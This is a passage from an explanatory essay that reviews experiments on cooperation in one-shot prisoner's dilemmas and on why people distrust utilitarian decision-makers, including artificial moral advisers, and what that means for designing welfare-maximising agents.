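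*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) comes closer to a real conflict because its language models played against opponents. Some opponents always cooperated, some always defected, and others were language models. Every model cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in a public goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a common pool. This may be because players can contribute part of what they have in the public goods game but must either cooperate or defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

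### Why people cooperate in a single game

Human adversaries aren't always selfish. Many people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that they will play only once, with a stranger who can't reward or punish them later. They might want to increase the total payoff, keep the payoffs equal or help whoever would be worst off.

A 2016 experiment by Gary Charness and colleagues gives some support to the first explanation. When they raised the payoff each player got for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, the cooperation rate rose from about 23% to 60%. But the two players always got the same amount when both cooperated, so the other two motives could also explain the result.

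*Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schneider and Shields, 2022) separated motives for cooperation by raising only one player's payoff. In the basic games, a lone defector gets $7 and the cooperator gets $1. Mutual cooperation pays both players $4 in one version, while in another it pays one player $4 and the other $6. Every participant played six games, moving both simultaneously and in turn. Participants saw no results until they had made all their decisions, and the researchers paid them for only one game.

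Someone who cared only about the total payoff would have more reason to cooperate in the unequal version, where mutual cooperation produces a total of $10 instead of $8. If only one player defects, the total is $8 in both versions. But the players due to receive $4 from mutual cooperation cooperated significantly less in the unequal version. An aversion to inequality can explain this, but a wish to help the worst off can't, because the lower payoff from mutual cooperation is $4 in both versions.

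The players due to receive $6 cooperated about as often as when they were due to receive $4 (36% and 34.7%), even though cooperation was worth $2 more to them. But when they moved second and knew the other player had cooperated, they cooperated significantly more often in the unequal version. Schneider and Shields conclude that players who gain more from an unequal arrangement act as if they care about the total, and players who gain less act as if they care about equality. Games with payoffs five times as large gave similar results, but the differences weren't always statistically significant.

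Equality might also matter because a player who is offered the smaller share may not want to cooperate, and the other player may defect because she expects this. An agent that increases the total by making only one side richer may therefore lose the other side's cooperation.

Other experiments have asked people to judge outcomes from outside the game. In the study by Moore and colleagues, people preferred the Nash product to the sum as a compromise. Participants saw exactly what each group would gain, and some also saw charts, so their preference is unlikely to come only from misunderstanding the numbers. The outcomes included years of life and waiting times as well as money, and 102 people took part in each condition. But people don't always put the worst off first. In a study by Bruner, which Moore and colleagues cite, participants preferred the higher total to the distribution that was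 best for the worst-off person.

Schneider and Shields cite a 2007 experiment by Ahn and colleagues in which people were more likely to cooperate after seeing the other player cooperate than when both chose at the same time. An agent might therefore gain by cooperating first and letting a human opponent see it. This would achieve nothing against the selfish adversary in the example game.

### Trust in utilitarian people and advisers

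Whether people cooperate with a welfare-maximiser also depends on what they expect it to do to them. *Inference of Trustworthiness From Intuitive Moral Judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) reports five studies using dilemmas such as whether to push one man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. Across the studies, participants rated people who rejected such sacrifices as more moral and trustworthy than people who accepted them.

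Participants also entrusted more money to people who rejected the sacrifice. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the recipient decides how much to return. Sending money raises the total, but returning it only moves it between the players. A welfare-maximiser that values both players' money equally therefore has no reason to return any. Participants who expect a utilitarian to keep the money could be right even if the utilitarian calculates welfare without error. However, the study measured how much people trusted utilitarians, and someone who would sacrifice one person to save five might still return the money.

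Later work found that people distrust some utilitarian judgements but not others. For *Moral Dilemmas and Trust in Leaders During a Global Health Crisis* (2021), Everett, Colombatto and colleagues surveyed almost 24,000 people in 22 countries about dilemmas from the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants trusted leaders less if they were willing to harm some people to save more, but trusted them more if they wanted to help everyone equally, wherever they lived. Both attitudes follow utilitarian principles, so a general dislike of calculating welfare can't explain the results.

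Myers and Everett (2025) extended this research to artificial advisers in *People Expect Artificial Moral Advisors to Be More Utilitarian and Distrust Utilitarian Moral Advisors*. In four studies with about 2,600 participants, people trusted artificial advisers less than human ones, and they trusted both kinds less when the advice was utilitarian. They also expected AI to make utilitarian decisions. Even participants who agreed with an artificial adviser's decision expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human adviser.

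People might distrust such an adviser because they doubt its calculations or because they object to its goals. The dilemmas usually state how many people each choice will save, so participants have less reason to doubt the calculations. The lower trust in AI in general is harder to interpret, because participants may also have doubted that a machine could understand a moral problem.

A designer would have to address these two kinds of distrust differently. Evidence that an agent's past estimates were accurate could reassure someone who doubts its calculations, but not someone who fears being sacrificed for the total, because a more accurate agent would be better at finding cases where sacrificing that person raises W. Someone with that fear would need a credible limit on what the agent may do.
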